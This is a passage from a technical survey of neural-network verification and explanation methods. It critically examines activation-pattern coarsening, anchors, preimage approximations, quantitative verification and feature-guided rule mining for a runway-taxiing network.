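Coarsen removed about two thirds of the conditions from the tumour patterns and about a third from the digit patterns, which still fix nearly half of the network's 1,024 neurons. Smaller patterns that still guarantee the output may exist, because Coarsen does not search for the smallest one.

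Geng and colleagues report no running times. At five minutes per call, the 751 calls for the digit 0 could take up to 63 hours, and StochCoarsen's 33 calls would take less than three hours.

Those 33 calls are far fewer than the theory would suggest. If a minimal pattern has 480 of the 751 neurons, the bound for StochCoarsen is about 9,100 calls, 12 times as many as Coarsen makes. The theoretical setting would free only one or two neurons per attempt. StochCoarsen went from 751 neurons to 532 in 33 calls, so it freed an average of about seven per call, and more per successful call if any failed. If all of Coarsen's 480 neurons were indispensable, seven randomly chosen neurons would avoid them less than once in a thousand attempts. This suggests that the network has many alternative minimal patterns, and that most of Coarsen's 480 neurons are not needed in all of them.

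This weakens the claim that minimal patterns identify the neurons responsible for a robust prediction. Each pattern gives one set of neurons that is enough for a proof, and removing neurons in a different order could produce a quite different set. Geng and colleagues also don't say which layers the remaining neurons are in. If Coarsen went through the network from front to back, early neurons would have been the easiest to remove, leaving those close to the output, which provide little information beyond the prediction.

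The StochCoarsen patterns are probably not minimal, although Geng and colleagues say that the algorithm maintains minimality. A pattern of 532 neurons is minimal only if removing any one of them breaks the guarantee. A failed call can show this for at most one neuron in the final pattern, because if the call left out several of them, any of those might be the reason for the failure. So 33 calls can confirm that at most 33 of the 532 neurons are needed. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which searches for small subnetworks that reproduce a model's behaviour, calls a result *locally minimal* if no single part can be removed, and uses the weaker term *quasi-minimal* if at least one part cannot be removed.

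OptAdvPrune shows that a set of adversarial examples can be incomplete. It needed more than one verifier call for four of the five classes, because its first set of neurons was not enough for a proof within the time limit. For tumours with label 0, its 61 neurons include only 25 of the 31 that Coarsen kept. A random 61 of the 102 neurons would include about 18 or 19 of those 31, so the adversarial examples are informative. However, the 61 neurons are not an upper bound on the essential neurons unless Coarsen kept the other six only because of timeouts. For the digit 4, OptAdvPrune removed only 13 of 712 conditions.

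### How many test cases the coarser patterns cover

Coarsen raised the share of tumour test cases that satisfy their label's pattern from 81.40% to 95.35% for label 0 and from 80.28% to 94.37% for label 1. These percentages fit totals of 43 and 71 test cases, so the increases were six cases for label 0 and ten for label 1.

Coarsen's digit patterns cover 98.78% of the test images of a 0, 98.59% of a 1 and 97.45% of a 4. The size of the improvement is less certain because the paper gives two sets of coverages for the starting patterns. The main table lists 71.51%, 70.11% and 75.24%, but no whole number of the 980, 1,135 and 982 test images gives these percentages. The appendix repeats the Coarsen results under the digits 2, 3 and 5, with starting coverages of 80.51%, 85.11% and 80.24%. These match 789 images of a 0, 966 of a 1 and 788 of a 4, and 85% is also close to the 84% that Geng and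 colleagues reported for the digit 1 in their earlier paper. Coarsening therefore probably raised the coverage from 80–85% to 97–99%.

The appendix also repeats the Coarsen results for 0, 1 and 4 under the digits 7, 8 and 9, so it gives no credible evidence for 9. The earlier paper found a counterexample to its pattern for 9 at the same threshold in a four-layer network. If the network is the same, Coarsen should have returned nothing for 9.

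According to the text, OptAdvPrune also reduces coverage by more than 5% on average compared with the starting pattern. This is impossible because OptAdvPrune only removes conditions, so every image that satisfies the starting pattern also satisfies the new one. The main table shows an increase for all three digits, while the appendix shows decreases under some of the others.

High coverage makes a pattern less useful as a certificate. Under the mined patterns, an image that satisfied the pattern of its predicted digit was rarely mislabelled. More images satisfy a coarser pattern, including more that the network mislabels, and a pattern that covers every image labelled 0 adds no information beyond the label. Geng and colleagues don't report how many images of other digits satisfy the coarser patterns.

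### Estimating the volume of a region

A test set shows how many realistic inputs a pattern covers, but not how large its region is. Calculating the exact volume is intractable in high dimensions, so Geng and colleagues estimate it with a box:

1. Among the training points that satisfy the pattern, pick the one whose greatest distance to any of the others is smallest.
2. From this point, change one input at a time, in both directions, until the pattern no longer holds. A binary search finds the limits.
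3. Multiply the widths of all the resulting ranges.

By this measure, Coarsen enlarged the region by a factor of $10^5$ for both tumour labels and by $10^8$, $10^6$ and $10^9$ for the digits 0, 1 and 4. The digit factors are so large because each image has 784 dimensions, and growing every side of a 784-dimensional box by just 2.7% multiplies its volume by about $10^9$. The tumour data has only 30 inputs, so a factor of $10^5$ means that the sides grew by about 47% on average, a much larger change than for the digits.

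The box also approximates the region poorly. The method checks the pattern only while changing one input at a time from the central point, so most of the box may lie outside the region. In two dimensions, the diamond $|x_1| + |x_2| \le 1$ fills half of the square that this method would draw around it. In ten dimensions, the corresponding shape fills less than a millionth of its box. The boxes from 2019, by contrast, had to lie entirely inside the region.

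### The "weak left" region of ACAS Xu

The collision-avoidance network allows a more direct comparison because a two-dimensional plot can show the inputs that lead to one advisory. Geng and colleagues measured how much of the "weak left" region each method could verify in a head-on encounter where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict."

| Precondition | Share of the "weak left" region |
|---|---|
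| Balls around three reference points | 4.23% |
| A separate pattern for each of the three points and its neighbourhood | 7.64% |
| One pattern learned from the three points together | 10.61% |
| One pattern learned from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern after coarsening | 32.43% |

Most of the improvement came from using more data. Learning from the whole region instead of three points multiplied the coverage by 2.5, and coarsening then raised it by less than a quarter. With inputs from all over the region, more neurons are on for some inputs and off for others. The mining rule leaves those neurons unconstrained, so the pattern is already fairly coarse before any verifier call.

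Even the coarsened pattern leaves out two thirds of the region. If it is minimal, freeing another neuron would make the rule false, so covering the rest requires more patterns. The 2019 study found the same advisory spread across hundreds of small patterns.

In the published conference version, a coarser pattern also extends the verified region, but the figures are different. Geng and colleagues write there that the region grows from 21.37% to 54.43% "of the total area", and they do not explain why the figures changed.

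### The VGG-19 patterns were never verified

Geng and colleagues also applied OptAdvPrune to five classes of VGG-19, a large image classifier, using the 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers. They state that verification was impossible at this scale. No verifier checked the resulting patterns, so these are likely properties at best, not proven ones. The 2026 competition proofs for the similar VGG-16 don't verify patterns of this kind, because they concern small regions around individual images.

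Part of the support for them comes from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a class score. When Geng and colleagues removed the neurons outside the pattern from this calculation, the highlighted areas hardly changed. This suggests that the remaining neurons carry much of the information about those images, but it doesn't prove that every image satisfying the pattern gets the same label.

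They also tested the patterns against attacks, using images that the network labelled correctly and that satisfied their class pattern. They generated 100 adversarial examples from each image with the same two attacks, and none satisfied the pattern. This is a weak test of OptAdvPrune, because the algorithm keeps every neuron on which its own adversarial examples disagree with the starting pattern. The pruned pattern therefore excludes every example used to build it that the starting pattern excluded, and probably excludes similar ones too. The original, finer patterns automatically reject the same images.

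The attacks searched only for a wrong label, whereas an attacker who knew about the check would also try to satisfy the pattern. The patterns covered only about 40% of their class's training images on average, so a program that rejected every image outside the pattern would also reject most ordinary photographs.

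## Properties stated directly on the inputs

Some methods state the precondition on the inputs themselves, without using the hidden neurons. A program can then check the condition before it runs the network, and a person can read it if the inputs have a meaning. To find which inputs an activation pattern covers, someone has to translate it into ranges, as with the boxes from 2019, or run the network on each input and look at its neurons.

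### Anchors: short rules found by sampling

An *anchor* is a rule about a few features of an input that nearly always fixes the prediction, whatever the other features are. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a model that labels reviews as positive or negative. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is that the words "not" and "bad" both occur. If they do, the model almost always predicts "positive".

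"Almost always" needs a definition. Let $x$ be the input, $A$ a rule that $x$ satisfies, and $D$ a probability distribution over altered versions of $x$. The *precision* of $A$ is the probability that an altered version $z$ gets the same label as $x$, given that $z$ satisfies the rule. $A$ is an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\Pr_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\big[\text{label}(z) = \text{label}(x)\big] \ge \tau.$$

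Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95. They define the *coverage* of a rule as the probability that a sample from $D$ satisfies it, which is its support under $D$.

The search goes in the opposite direction to iterative relaxation. It starts with no conditions and adds them one at a time:

1. Extend each current rule by one more feature of $x$.
2. Estimate the precision of each new rule by running the model on samples that satisfy it, and keep the ten best.
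3. Accept a rule as an anchor if the lower end of its confidence interval is above $\tau$. Among the anchors found, remember the one with the highest coverage.
4. Drop every rule with lower coverage than that anchor, since further conditions can only reduce coverage. Stop when no candidates are left.

Most of the computation is in the second step. Giving every candidate the same number of samples would waste most of them on poor rules, so the algorithm treats the choice as a *bandit problem*, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. It repeatedly samples from the rule with the best estimate and from the most promising alternative, until their estimates are far enough apart. Ribeiro and colleagues report that an explanation took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

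The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any classifier, but its guarantee is statistical: $P(\text{precision} \ge \tau) \ge 1 - \delta$, with $\delta = 0.05$ in the experiments. A correct anchor may have exceptions in up to 5% of the sampled cases, and there is also up to a 5% chance that the samples were unrepresentative and the rule is not an anchor.

A proved rule stays true when a condition is added, and every search for minimal patterns relies on this, but adding a condition to an anchor can lower its precision. For example, the 5% of sentences that break the rule about "not" and "bad" might all contain the same third word, and a rule that also required this word would then be wrong every time. Because anchors allow exceptions, two anchors with different predictions can also apply to the same input, which is impossible for proved rules. Ribeiro and colleagues consider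 this unlikely and suggest alerting the user if it happens.

### How anchors depend on the sampling distribution

The 95% is measured over samples from $D$, so it depends on how $D$ is chosen. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replace words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words similar to the originals. For tabular data, they fix the features in the rule and draw the rest from a validation set. For images, they keep some patches of the photograph and lay another photograph over the rest.

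The image version produces unrealistic pictures. An anchor for the label "beagle" consists of several parts of the dog, and the network still predicts "beagle" with over 90% confidence when the rest of the picture shows water, sky or a human body. So the network does not need to see legs, for instance. However, this is weak evidence of how well the rule would work on ordinary photographs, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn against comparing such explanations across images.

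Across three tabular datasets and three types of model, the anchors' average precision on separate test sets was above 95% in seven of the nine combinations. The other two, at 94.8% and 93.4%, were both for models predicting whether released prisoners would be arrested again. Precision below 95% on a test set does not contradict the guarantee, which covers only the sampling distribution. Coverage varied much more than precision. An average anchor applied to 28.6% of the test cases for a simple model of loan defaults, but to only 1.1% for the neural network that predicted rearrest.

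People seem to use these rules well. In one study, 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course predicted a model's answers to questions about an image. Those who had seen one anchor were right 93% of the time when they made a prediction. With LIME, an earlier method that gives each feature a weight, the figure was 57.5%, slightly worse than with no explanation. The anchor group answered far fewer questions (32% against 72%) because they could see when the rule did not apply.

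Near a decision boundary, an anchor may need almost every feature of the input, so it explains little. In its overview of the method, the Alan Turing Institute adds that continuous features must first be split into ranges, which creates arbitrary thresholds, and that checking precision takes many samples when there are many features.

### Inner and outer approximations

A method that uses the network's weights can prove the rules it finds. The *preimage* of an output is the set of all inputs that lead to it. Computing the preimage exactly is usually infeasible, so most tools compute simpler sets inside or around it. These sets are *polytopes*, flat-faced regions defined by a list of linear inequalities.

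An inner approximation gives a sufficient condition for the output, and an outer approximation gives a necessary one:

$$x \in \text{inner} \;\Rightarrow\; P(F(x)) \;\Rightarrow\; x \in \text{outer}.$$

Only the inner approximation is a precondition in the sense of property inference, because every input in it gives the output, though it may miss other inputs that do. The outer approximation contains all the inputs that give the output and possibly some that don't, so no input outside it can produce the output. This is useful when the output is, for example, a dangerous command.

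The four-neuron network from earlier shows how a tool finds both. Take the inputs with $2 \le x_1 \le 4$ and $0 \le x_2 \le 2$, and the postcondition that class 1 wins ($y_1 > 0$). In this box, $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ are never negative, so the first layer passes them on unchanged. The sums entering N21 and N22 are then

$$p = 0.3x_1 - 0.7x_2 \quad\text{and}\quad q = -0.4x_1 + 0.6x_2,$$

and $y_1 = \text{ReLU}(p) - \text{ReLU}(q)$. Over the box, $p$ runs from −0.8 to 1.2 and $q$ from −1.6 to 0.4, so both neurons can switch.

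*Linear relaxation* replaces the bent ReLU with two straight lines, one below it and one above. If a neuron's sum $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. To bound $y_1$ from below, use the lower line for N21, with $\alpha = 1$, and the upper line for N22. To bound it from above, swap them:

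$$0.38x_1 - 0.82x_2 - 0.32 \;\le\; y_1 \;\le\; 0.58x_1 - 1.02x_2 + 0.48.$$

Wherever the left side is positive, class 1 must win. Wherever the right side is zero or negative, it cannot.

| Set | Condition | Share of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Inner approximation | $0.38x_1 - 0.82x_2 > 0.32$ | 50% |
| Exact preimage | $0.3x_1 - 0.7x_2 > 0$ | 64% |
| Outer approximation | $0.58x_1 - 1.02x_2 > -0.48$ | 97% |

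The point (4, 1) satisfies the inner condition, so class 1 wins there. The outer condition fails at (2, 1.9), so class 1 cannot win there. Only the outer condition holds at (2, 0.7) and (3, 1.5), so the approximations do not determine the result at either point. Class 1 actually wins at (2, 0.7), and the scores tie at (3, 1.5).

The size of the inner approximation depends heavily on $\alpha$, and with $\alpha = 0$ for N21 it would be empty. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, therefore draw random points from the region and adjust the values of $\alpha$ step by step so that the polytope contains as many of the points as possible. Every $\alpha$ in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so the sampling affects the size of the polytope but not its correctness.

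### Splitting the region to close the gap

These tools split the region, as verifiers do, because the straight lines fit the ReLU better over a shorter range. In the example, the inner approximation covers 78% of the exact preimage. Cutting the box at $x_2 = 1$ raises the coverage to 90%, because N22 can no longer switch in the lower half.

The alternative is to split on a neuron. Dividing the box along the line $q = 0$ makes N22 inactive on one side and active on the other, so neither part needs a relaxation for it. The inner approximation then covers all of class 1. Splitting again on N21 makes the outer approximation exact too.

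Zhang and colleagues repeat such splits, each time choosing the part with the largest estimated gap between the preimage and its polytope. They prove that a split never makes the total approximation smaller, so a user can stop at any time with a valid result.

Splitting on inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving each input's range once produces four parts for two inputs and $2^{784}$ for a digit image, so Zhang and colleagues split on neurons for images. The table shows some of their results. The program stopped when it reached its target coverage (90% for the parking and aircraft tasks, 75% for the others) or its limit on the number of splits.

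| Task | Inputs that vary | Polytopes | Share of the preimage covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of four parking spaces (average) | 2 | 4 | 93.7% | 0.7 s |
| Vertical aircraft collision avoidance (average) | 3 | 12 | 91.0% | 11 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 32 | 76.5% | 27 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 159 | 75.0% | 135 s |
| Digit, noise up to 0.08 on every pixel | 784 | 522 | 75.1% | 306 s |
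| Digit, noise up to 0.09 on every pixel | 784 | 733 | 16.5% | 507 s |
| Digit, 4 × 4 patch in the centre | 16 | 678 | 38.2% | 456 s |
| Digit, 6 × 6 patch in a corner | 36 | 2 | 100% | 9 s |

An exact method took almost an hour for each parking space and nearly two hours for each aircraft network, although these networks have only about 20 hidden neurons. It also produced 131 polytopes on average for the aircraft networks, compared with 12.

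The number of inputs does not predict the difficulty. A corner patch with 36 free pixels was easy, while a central patch with 16 was hard. Zhang and colleagues suspect that central pixels influence the output more, so more neurons can switch. Raising the noise from 0.08 to 0.09 reduced the coverage from three quarters to a sixth.

The digit results also cover much less than 784 inputs might suggest, because each concerns only altered versions of a single image, like the small balls in ordinary robustness proofs. Geng and colleagues found activation patterns that cover most images of the digit 1, but nobody has computed polytopes that contain most images of a 5.

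The polytopes are proved correct, but their coverage is estimated from random points. For noise of 0.04 on one digit, the verifier α,β-CROWN gave no answer after 267 seconds, whereas Zhang and colleagues took 3 seconds to find two polytopes that covered 100% of the region "up to sampling error". This does not prove robustness, because random noise rarely fools a network and adversarial examples could lie in an uncovered part of the region too small for any sampled point to hit.

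### Faster tools for images

*PREMAP* (2024) combined inner and outer approximations in one tool. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster version, PREMAP2, which chooses neurons to split by how loose their relaxation is and draws new sample points when a part of the region has too few left. On the pole-balancing task, with both tools splitting on neurons, PREMAP2 reached 78% coverage in 21 seconds, while PREMAP had reached 27% after ten minutes.

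Another experiment used traffic-sign classifiers for colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, in which an attacker may fill a patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels with any colours. Within ten minutes, PREMAP2 reached 90% coverage for 85% of the patches on a fully connected network and 70% on a convolutional one, compared with 50% and 36% for the older tool.

This allows a stricter version of a common way to explain an image classifier, which is to cover part of the image and see whether the label changes. The result normally depends on what replaces the covered part, as it does for anchors. Björklund and colleagues instead estimate the share of all possible fillings that leave the label unchanged. On a speed-limit sign, the patches that mattered were near the digit 5. However, in about a fifth of their test explanations, they found no patch that could change the label. Each patch could also take up to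 ten minutes, whereas standard methods produce a whole explanation in a few seconds at most.

### Tracing a collision backwards

The ACAS Xu proofs left open which states can lead to a collision several steps later, a question suited to outer approximations. In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) enclose these states with flat boundaries. For each boundary, they choose a direction $c$ and compute a lower bound $m$ such that $c \cdot x \ge m$ for every input $x$ that gives the specified output. Combining the bounds for many directions encloses the set of these inputs, called the preimage, from all sides.

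Good bounds are hard to get here because the input is limited only to the whole permitted range, which barely constrains the neurons' values. Kotha and colleagues therefore also use the output condition to tighten the neurons' ranges. A neuron in an early layer may switch state across the full input range but stay in one state for every input that leads to the collision.

They tested this on a simple model of a moving object, with position and velocity as its two inputs. Ten steps before a collision, their outer set had 1.46 times the volume of the true one and took 18 seconds to compute. The best earlier tool took 43 seconds and produced a set with about 4,000 times the true volume. For a drone with six inputs, their set was more than 250 times smaller than the earlier tool's, though they went back only one step.

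A single convex set cannot closely fit a preimage made of separate pieces. Kotha and colleagues trained a network to recognise unfamiliar inputs, using two clusters of familiar points in a plane. One convex outer set was 4.39 times as large as the region the network accepts as familiar, while a union of four sets, one per quadrant, was 1.14 times as large.

Björklund and colleagues added an inner approximation to the same example. The network always classifies inputs in the inner set as familiar and inputs outside the outer set as unfamiliar, so it only has to be run on inputs between the two. These guarantees cover only the network's classification, which may be wrong.

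The method has not yet been shown to enclose preimages for networks with many inputs. Kotha and colleagues report results for an object detector with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs, but there they used the output condition to speed up ordinary robustness proofs. They expect the method to work best with simple boxes when there are many inputs. The computation needed to tighten every layer's bounds grows with the square of the network's depth.

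### What fraction of inputs satisfies a property

If a rule is false, a counterexample does not show whether it fails on one input in a billion or on half of them. *Quantitative verification* asks for the fraction. For an input region $I$ and a required proportion $p$, the property is

$$\frac{\text{volume of } \{x \in I : P(F(x))\}}{\text{volume of } I} \;\ge\; p.$$

An inner approximation gives a lower bound on this fraction and an outer one gives an upper bound. In the four-neuron example, class 1 wins in at least 50% and at most 97% of the box. Showing that a bad output is rare requires an upper bound, so outer approximations are useful for quantitative verification. Zhang and colleagues write that they are not applicable to it, which is right when the goal is to show that a good output is common.

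Counting counterexamples is harder than finding one. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) proves that the counting problem is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Its method applies to binarized networks, whose weights and neuron outputs take only two values. The method translates the network into a formula and estimates the number of solutions, with a guaranteed limit on the error.

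For ReLU networks, Zhang and colleagues split the region until the estimated volume of the polytopes reaches the target. Computing the exact volume is slow, so they do it only at that point, and they continue splitting if the exact volume is below the target. The polytopes do not overlap, so their volumes add up. If the splits are on neurons, the method eventually gives a correct yes or no for every ReLU network, because after enough splits the network is linear in each part.

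The parking network provably gives the right answer on at least 95.2% of one parking space, and the proof took about a second. In one situation for the aircraft system, the drone is above the intruder and climbing while the intruder descends, so "clear of conflict" is always correct. The network gives this advisory for at least 90.8% of the inputs in this situation, which leaves up to 9.2% where it might order an unnecessary manoeuvre.

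Computing exact volumes becomes impractical with many inputs, so Björklund and colleagues report estimates with confidence intervals for images. With 2,000 samples, most intervals were less than one percentage point wide.

Volume also treats every input in the region as equally likely. Björklund and colleagues instead let some inputs count more than others, and test this on networks that predict whether a person has a high income. They count a network as fair if the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income differ by at most 15 percentage points. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) bounds such probabilities by repeatedly splitting the input region. For a network with two hidden neurons, the bounds were 56.4–57.4% for women and 67.8–68.8% for men, so the gap is within the limit.

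For a network with 15 hidden neurons, the same method still left a possible gap of 8 to 24 points after ten minutes. PREMAP2 narrowed the range to roughly 14 to 17 points in about half a minute. This still does not establish whether the network is fair, and PREMAP2's figures are averages of sampled estimates.

### Boxes with a small permitted error

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, give up the proof to get simpler regions. Their method, RF-ProVe, labels random inputs "yes" or "no" by whether the network gives the desired output, then trains many decision trees on them. Each leaf that contains only "yes" examples describes a box. RF-ProVe draws $n$ new points from the box and keeps the box only if the network gives the desired output for all of them.

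If less than a fraction $R$ of the box had the output, the chance that all $n$ points have it would be below $R^n$. To keep this chance at or below $\delta$, the method needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}.$$

For $R = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is 459 points. The number does not depend on how many inputs the network has, which is a major advantage over polytopes.

The guarantee applies to each box separately, so if the trees produce 1,000 bad boxes, about ten could pass. RF-ProVe also accepts a leaf without drawing new points if the leaf already contains $n$ training examples. But the tree selected that box because those examples were all positive, so they are not an independent test and the formula does not directly apply to them.

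Such errors are acceptable in some uses. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses a similar approximate search only to guide the training of a network that certifies safe states, and a formal verifier checks the final network.

### Comparing guarantees, readability and scale

| Method | If an input meets the condition | What a person has to read |
|---|---|---|
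| Anchors | the label is probably the same, for inputs drawn like the samples | a few features |
| RF-ProVe | the output probably holds, for points drawn evenly from the box | a range for each restricted input |
| Inner polytopes | the output is certain | inequalities that mix inputs |
| Outer polytopes | the output is possible, and certain not to occur if the condition fails | inequalities that mix inputs |

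Only the proved conditions hold up against an attacker, but a polytope in 784 dimensions is no easier to read than an activation pattern.

Boxes are easier to read, but they fit slanted boundaries badly. In the four-neuron example, one inequality describes the class 1 region exactly, while the largest box inside that region covers two thirds of it. The uncovered share grows quickly with the number of inputs. If ten positive inputs must add up to less than 1, the largest box fills only 0.04% of the region. A readable description of a large region may therefore need many boxes, which is the fragmentation that Marzari and colleagues try to avoid.

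Some recent work changes the network instead. *BernBRS* (2026) computes certified preimages for networks that replace the ReLU with Bernstein polynomials, whose properties help verification. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) builds a model whose preimages are exactly unions of ellipsoids, so they need no approximation. In principle, such a model can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. However, for $Q$ components and $d$ inputs, the error bound shrinks only in proportion to $Q^{-1/d}$. Halving the bound takes $2^d$ times as many components, or about a thousand times for ten inputs.

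## Rules for human-readable features in an aircraft-taxiing network

A requirement for a vision system is usually about things a person can see, for example "if the centre line is visible, the position error is small". Nobody can translate "the centre line is visible" into pixel ranges, and a rule about neuron 31 doesn't help the engineer who wrote the requirement. In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues (2023) tried to connect rules about neurons to features a person can see. They kept the decision-tree mining of 2019, but their tree predicts whether the image contains a feature, such as a runway line or a shadow, instead of predicting the network's output.

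Rules for human-readable features are only likely properties, supported by how often they hold on images that people have labelled. A verifier cannot prove that a pattern implies a visible centre line, because that statement is also about the runway and no formula defines a visible line. It can prove a rule such as "this pattern implies class 5", which is about the network alone.

### The taxiing network and its 450 labelled images

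TaxiNet takes a camera image of a runway and estimates the distance in metres and the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centre line. The version in the study came from Boeing and has 24 layers, including three dense (fully connected) layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons just before the output. The experts accept an output if it is within 1 metre and 5 degrees of the true values. *Case Study: Analysis of Autonomous Center line Tracking Neural Networks* had already applied the group's rule-mining tool, Prophecy, to a taxiing network.

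Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues worked with the experts to list ten features, including the centre line, shadows, skid marks, the aircraft's position and heading, and the weather. They then labelled 450 test images by hand. Before learning any rules, they could see from the labels that every image was from a cloudy day with good visibility. Without night images, a tree can't learn to separate day from night. The published rules cover five of the ten features.

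The researchers used half of the labelled images to learn the rules and the other half to test them. The trees split on thresholds for neuron values in a dense layer instead of on/off states, so each rule describes a box in activation space. As in 2019, the researchers kept only leaves without exceptions, and for each feature value they chose the rule that covered the most images. If an image satisfies neither the rule for "present" nor the rule for "absent", the method gives no answer.

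### How well the rules worked on new images

As with anchors, a rule's precision is the share of matching inputs for which the rule is right. *Recall* is the share of images with the feature that satisfy the rule. The table gives both for the test half. Its figures are as reprinted in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025), a replication study named after the original.

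| Feature | Conditions in the rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre line present | 4 | 93% | 100% |
| Centre line absent | 2 | 100% | 12% |
| Shadow present | 3 | 100% | 69% |
| Shadow absent | 3 | 97% | 100% |
| Dark skid marks | 2 | 94% | 44% |
| Light skid marks | 4 | 93% | 95% |
| No skid marks | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Aircraft left of the line | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| Aircraft right of the line | 3 | 92% | 95% |
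| Aircraft on the line | 6 | 14% | 46% |
| Heading away from the line | 3 | 62% | 91% |
| Heading towards the line | 7 | 74% | 17% |

Several rules work well with only three or four conditions. Others fail badly, although each was perfect on the images it came from. Only five images supported the rule for "no skid marks". With 160 neurons to choose from, a tree can easily find a threshold that happens to separate five images from the rest.

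The 93% precision for a visible centre line is also less impressive because most images show one. Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues used their rules to label all 2,000 test images, and 1,822 satisfied the rule for "present". If the rates in the table carried over, about 1,694 of these would show a line, and none of the remaining test images would. A rule that accepted every image would then have a precision of 85%. The actual rule would have accepted about 128 of the 306 images without a line, or 42%.

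The second network in the study was YOLOv4-Tiny, which detects objects in street scenes. The images came from nuImages, a public driving dataset whose labels already record details such as whether a vehicle is parked, so the researchers didn't have to label them again. They learned rules from 2,000 images and tested them on another 2,000. Precision ranged from 69% to 91% in the reprinted results, though the original text gives 69–74%, and recall ranged from 20% to 59%. The rules used at most 29 conditions on a layer with 798,720 neurons. The researchers call this striking, but the layer has about 400 neurons for every image used to learn the rules, so some short rules would fit those images by chance. Precision was 100% on those images and lower on the test images, which suggests that this happened here.

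### The replication and the ensembles

Formica and colleagues could not repeat the original experiments because the taxiing network is proprietary and neither the code nor the retrained YOLO network was available. They rewrote the method and tested it on MNIST digits and on microscope images of three types of lymphoma. Average precision on new images was above 99% for both, and recall was 60% for the digits and 46% for the lymphomas.

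These figures do not show that the method would work for runway features. The "features" in the replication are the classes the network was trained to recognise, or groups of them. "Circle", for instance, means the digit is 0, 6, 8 or 9. A good classifier has to separate these classes in its last layers, but nothing in TaxiNet's training required it to represent shadows. The lymphoma test is easier still, because the team kept only image patches that a published classifier labelled with a score above 95%, then extracted rules from a network of the same design.

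The replication is more informative about how stable the rules are when a network is retrained. On LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, the best rule for "circle" had a recall of 50%. When the team retrained the same architecture for a different software version, recall rose to 71%. Across five lymphoma networks trained on different parts of the data, average recall ranged from 67% to 90%, while average precision varied by about two percentage points. An engineer who retrains a network therefore has to extract and test the rules again.

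A simple way to raise low recall, already suggested in the 2023 study, is to use more than one rule per feature. Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026) do this in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* by joining several rules with "or". Since the leaves of a tree do not overlap, the recalls of rules from the same tree add up. In their illustration, two rules cover 2,900 and 1,100 of the 4,000 images with a feature, so together they cover all of them. Precisions do not add up. The rules have 31 and 221 false matches, so their precisions are 98.9% and 83.3% separately and 94.1% combined.

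Using the ten best rules per feature raised test recall by 26% for digits and 31% for lymphomas, apparently in percentage points, and lowered precision by less than 1%. However, ten rules are harder to read than one. In the replication, single rules for digits averaged 23 conditions, so ten rules of that length would have more than 200.

### From a requirement to the network's neurons

Feature rules can connect a requirement to the network in two steps. Let $\sigma$ be the activation condition for a visible centre line and $P$ the condition that the output must meet:

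$$\text{line visible in } x \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma(x), \qquad\qquad \sigma(x) \;\Rightarrow\; P(F(x)).$$

Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues propose replacing the feature in the requirement with $\sigma$ and checking the second implication with a verifier. This resembles the split proofs for ACAS Xu, which used a layer pattern as the intermediate step. The part of TaxiNet after the first dense layer is small, with 60 hidden neurons, so the verifier could skip the large convolutional part. The researchers planned to use Marabou but did not report a proof.

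The first implication can only be tested on labelled images, and recall measures it. The mining method, however, selects for precision, which measures the opposite implication, from $\sigma$ to the feature. The rule for "aircraft left of the line" has a precision of 100% on the test images, but a proof based on it would not cover the quarter of such images that don't satisfy it. The centre-line rule has a recall of 100%, but on at most 225 images. A rule that missed 1% of images with a line would still have a recall of 100% on 225 such images about one time in ten.

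$P$ is also a problem, because "the error is small" compares the output with the aircraft's true position, which varies between images and is not available to the verifier. The box $\sigma$ contains activations from many positions, so no single output is right for all of them. A requirement about the output alone would avoid this, for example that the network never places the aircraft to the right of the line when it is on the left. The rule for "left" could supply the precondition.

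For the original requirement, the study provides measurements but no proof. The network was less accurate on images with shadows or dark skid marks, and it performed poorly when the centre line was missing. Developers can use the rules to find more such images for retraining. They can also make a visible centre line part of the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. However, the accuracy comparison is partly circular where the rules supplied the labels. In those cases, an image is labelled "no centre line" because it produces certain activations, and those activations may be associated with large errors for a reason other than a missing centre line.

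### Whether the network uses the feature

A *probe* is a classifier trained on a network's activations to see whether they contain some piece of information. Feature-guided analysis is a kind of probing. A typical probe draws one flat boundary through the space of activations and gives an answer for every input, while a feature rule describes a box and gives no answer outside it. In their paper on Prophecy, Gopinath and colleagues note that probing requires a separate step, such as an intervention, to establish a causal link to the output. They say their own rules differ because the postcondition can be the output itself, but this reason does not apply to rules whose postcondition is a human label.

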